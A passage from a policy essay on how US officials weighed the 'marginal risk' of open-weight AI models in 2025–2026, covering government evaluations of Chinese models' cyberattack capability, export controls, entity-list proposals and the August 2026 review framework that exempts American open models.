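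CAISI went on to test the best Chinese open models as they improved. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). This is an official estimate of the lag NTIA wanted the government to measure, but it covers only one model at one time.

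CAISI also now assesses models quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and by July 8 CAISI had concluded that it was probably the most capable open model at its release. Three weeks is fast enough to be useful even if open models are only a few months behind. But anyone could already download GLM-5.2 by then, so CAISI can use this kind of test to warn defenders but not to influence the decision to publish a model.

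The most worrying results concern Moonshot's Kimi K3. American and British testers gave models access to a simulated company network and counted how many steps of a long attack each completed. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports these averages:

| Model | Average steps completed |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model at cyber tasks | 11 |
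| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |

The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so it would be wrong to say that Kimi K3 is 60 percent as good as the American models. The agencies concluded that, when told to attack and given a way in, it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on a software flaw. This was also higher than GLM-5.2's score.

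These tests supply much of the evidence that NTIA's version of marginal risk requires. Kimi K3 clearly improved on the best earlier open model. The closed models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but their developers can watch for misuse. To finish the analysis, somebody would have to compare Kimi K3 with ordinary hacking tools, look at how well small companies can defend themselves, and decide how much extra risk is too much.

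The British institute warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But without a threshold, no American official had to say whether 17 steps called for a response. If NTIA's plan had been in operation, a result like this should have led to a response, even if that meant helping small companies fix their systems.

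### Proposals to limit open models in 2026

The administration has been willing to restrict closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this case with open-weight models, where export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

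Most of the proposals about open weights concerned Chinese companies. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with foreign organisations. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Officials discussed discouraging American companies from using Chinese models, without banning them, through limits on government purchasing, security warnings and other pressure, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning training its own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. Some officials suggested export controls in retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent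 said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported.

These measures would do little to stop a criminal from using Kimi K3, because the weights are already on the internet. They would mainly affect law-abiding American companies that use or host Chinese models. That makes sense if the aim is to punish copying, protect American sales or reduce dependence on a rival. It makes much less sense as a response to misuse, because a hacker gets the same help from equally capable models whichever country they come from.

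Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the administration might restrict open models more generally. On July 24, NVIDIA and more than 200 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that restrictions could drive innovation abroad.

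The signers of the letter came closest to the academics' position when they requested protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They didn't use the word "marginal", which appeared in all 17 comments that NTIA quoted on the subject in 2024. The signers included EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, all of which had links to the paper's authors. The public letter was short, so the omission doesn't mean that they had abandoned the idea, but they evidently thought other arguments would work better on this administration.

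Some opposition to open weights was also economic. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replied that this misunderstands how markets create value, and recommended a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. An argument about investment could justify limiting open models even if they add no risk of misuse.

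### The August 2026 exemption

The administration made its own decision on August 4, when it showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, which companies submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are outside the review for now, though the government might want to test them later if their abilities jump.

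The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, as Hess (2026) noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. Tech Brew guessed in *The White House sets open weights free* that the administration wanted more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones.

The exemption seems backwards in one respect. Testing before release matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them afterward. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposed banning open models but argued that they should still be subject to efforts to reduce risks.

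There is still a decent marginal-risk argument for the exemption. The best American open models trail both the closed ones and the best Chinese open ones. Under NTIA's test, publishing another model weaker than Kimi K3 adds little risk, and testing could wait until an American open model was about to move ahead. The reported possibility of a later review fits this argument quite well, but no official seems to have made the argument publicly.

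Since then, policy has continued to favour American open models over Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October, the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as purchasing bans, as Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

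As an alternative, an article in Just Security proposed that the government and developers agree on one set of tests and risk thresholds for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. CAISI's parent agency could issue such standards as guidelines but couldn't make them binding. The proposal is closer to NTIA's monitoring plan than anything the administration is known to have adopted.

### Marginal risk outside the federal government

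Marginal risk fared better outside federal policy, though its meaning changed. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, backed by 30 countries, recommends judging open release by how far it raises or lowers a risk compared with closed models and other technology. This is close to the Princeton–Stanford definition, but it also covers cases where openness reduces risk. The report's writers included Kapoor and Bommasani, as well as Elizabeth Seger and Stephen Casper, who had argued for more caution. People who disagreed about policy could therefore accept the same definition, as had also happened in NTIA's consultation.

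California's June 2025 report on frontier AI policy uses "marginal risk" in the broader sense that Bommasani and others adopted around then, meaning the risk that any AI model, open or closed, adds to that of earlier technology. Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers, so the report continues Bommasani's own work rather than showing that outsiders had accepted the idea.

California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, uses a similar baseline without the term "marginal risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available, in much the same form, from a public source other than an AI model. Open models therefore can't become part of the baseline, and a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to someone else's published model. This avoids the build-up of small increases in risk that NTIA's test allows. The exclusion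 may not have come from the academic research, since a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had a similar one.

### Sound analysis or competition with China?

The main federal decisions look like this when judged by both their result and their reasons:

| Decision | Were American developers still free to publish weights? | Did officials reason from marginal risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Yes | Largely |
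| Revocation of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Yes | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, with encouragement | No, from innovation, research and American influence |
| Delay in listing DeepSeek, June 2026 | Yes, as the listing concerned Chinese firms | No, from relations with Beijing |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Yes, without prior testing | Unknown |

The policy may have lasted because the analysis was sound. Two administrations that agreed on little else about AI both did not restrict open weights. CAISI kept finding that open models trailed closed ones, and an American ban wouldn't have removed the Chinese models from the internet. Officials may also have discussed marginal risk in private, or accepted the conclusion so fully that they no longer saw a need to argue for it.

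The public record better fits the view that later federal policy kept only the conclusion. After January 2025, nearly all the stated reasons concern competition, and support for American open models grew while open models were becoming more capable of harm. A government relying on the marginal-risk test would have published a reassessment of the cyber risk after Kimi K3, even if it then kept the policy. The competition argument also didn't depend on the academic research. An article in Just Security made it in August 2026, warning that shutting down American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, and NTIA had made much the same point in 2024 without citing the paper.

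A different NTIA report also seems unlikely to have changed the policy for long. If the agency had recommended restrictions in July 2024, Biden would have had less than six months to impose them, and Trump would probably have dropped them along with the order and the export rule.

So far, concerns about competition and marginal risk have mostly supported the same policy, because American open models have been weaker than the best Chinese ones. They would conflict if an American company were about to publish a model that was better at cyberattacks than anything people could already download. Releasing it quickly would help American competitiveness, but the marginal-risk test would require officials to find out first how much risk the model added. The government's review, as reported, doesn't require the company to submit such a model.
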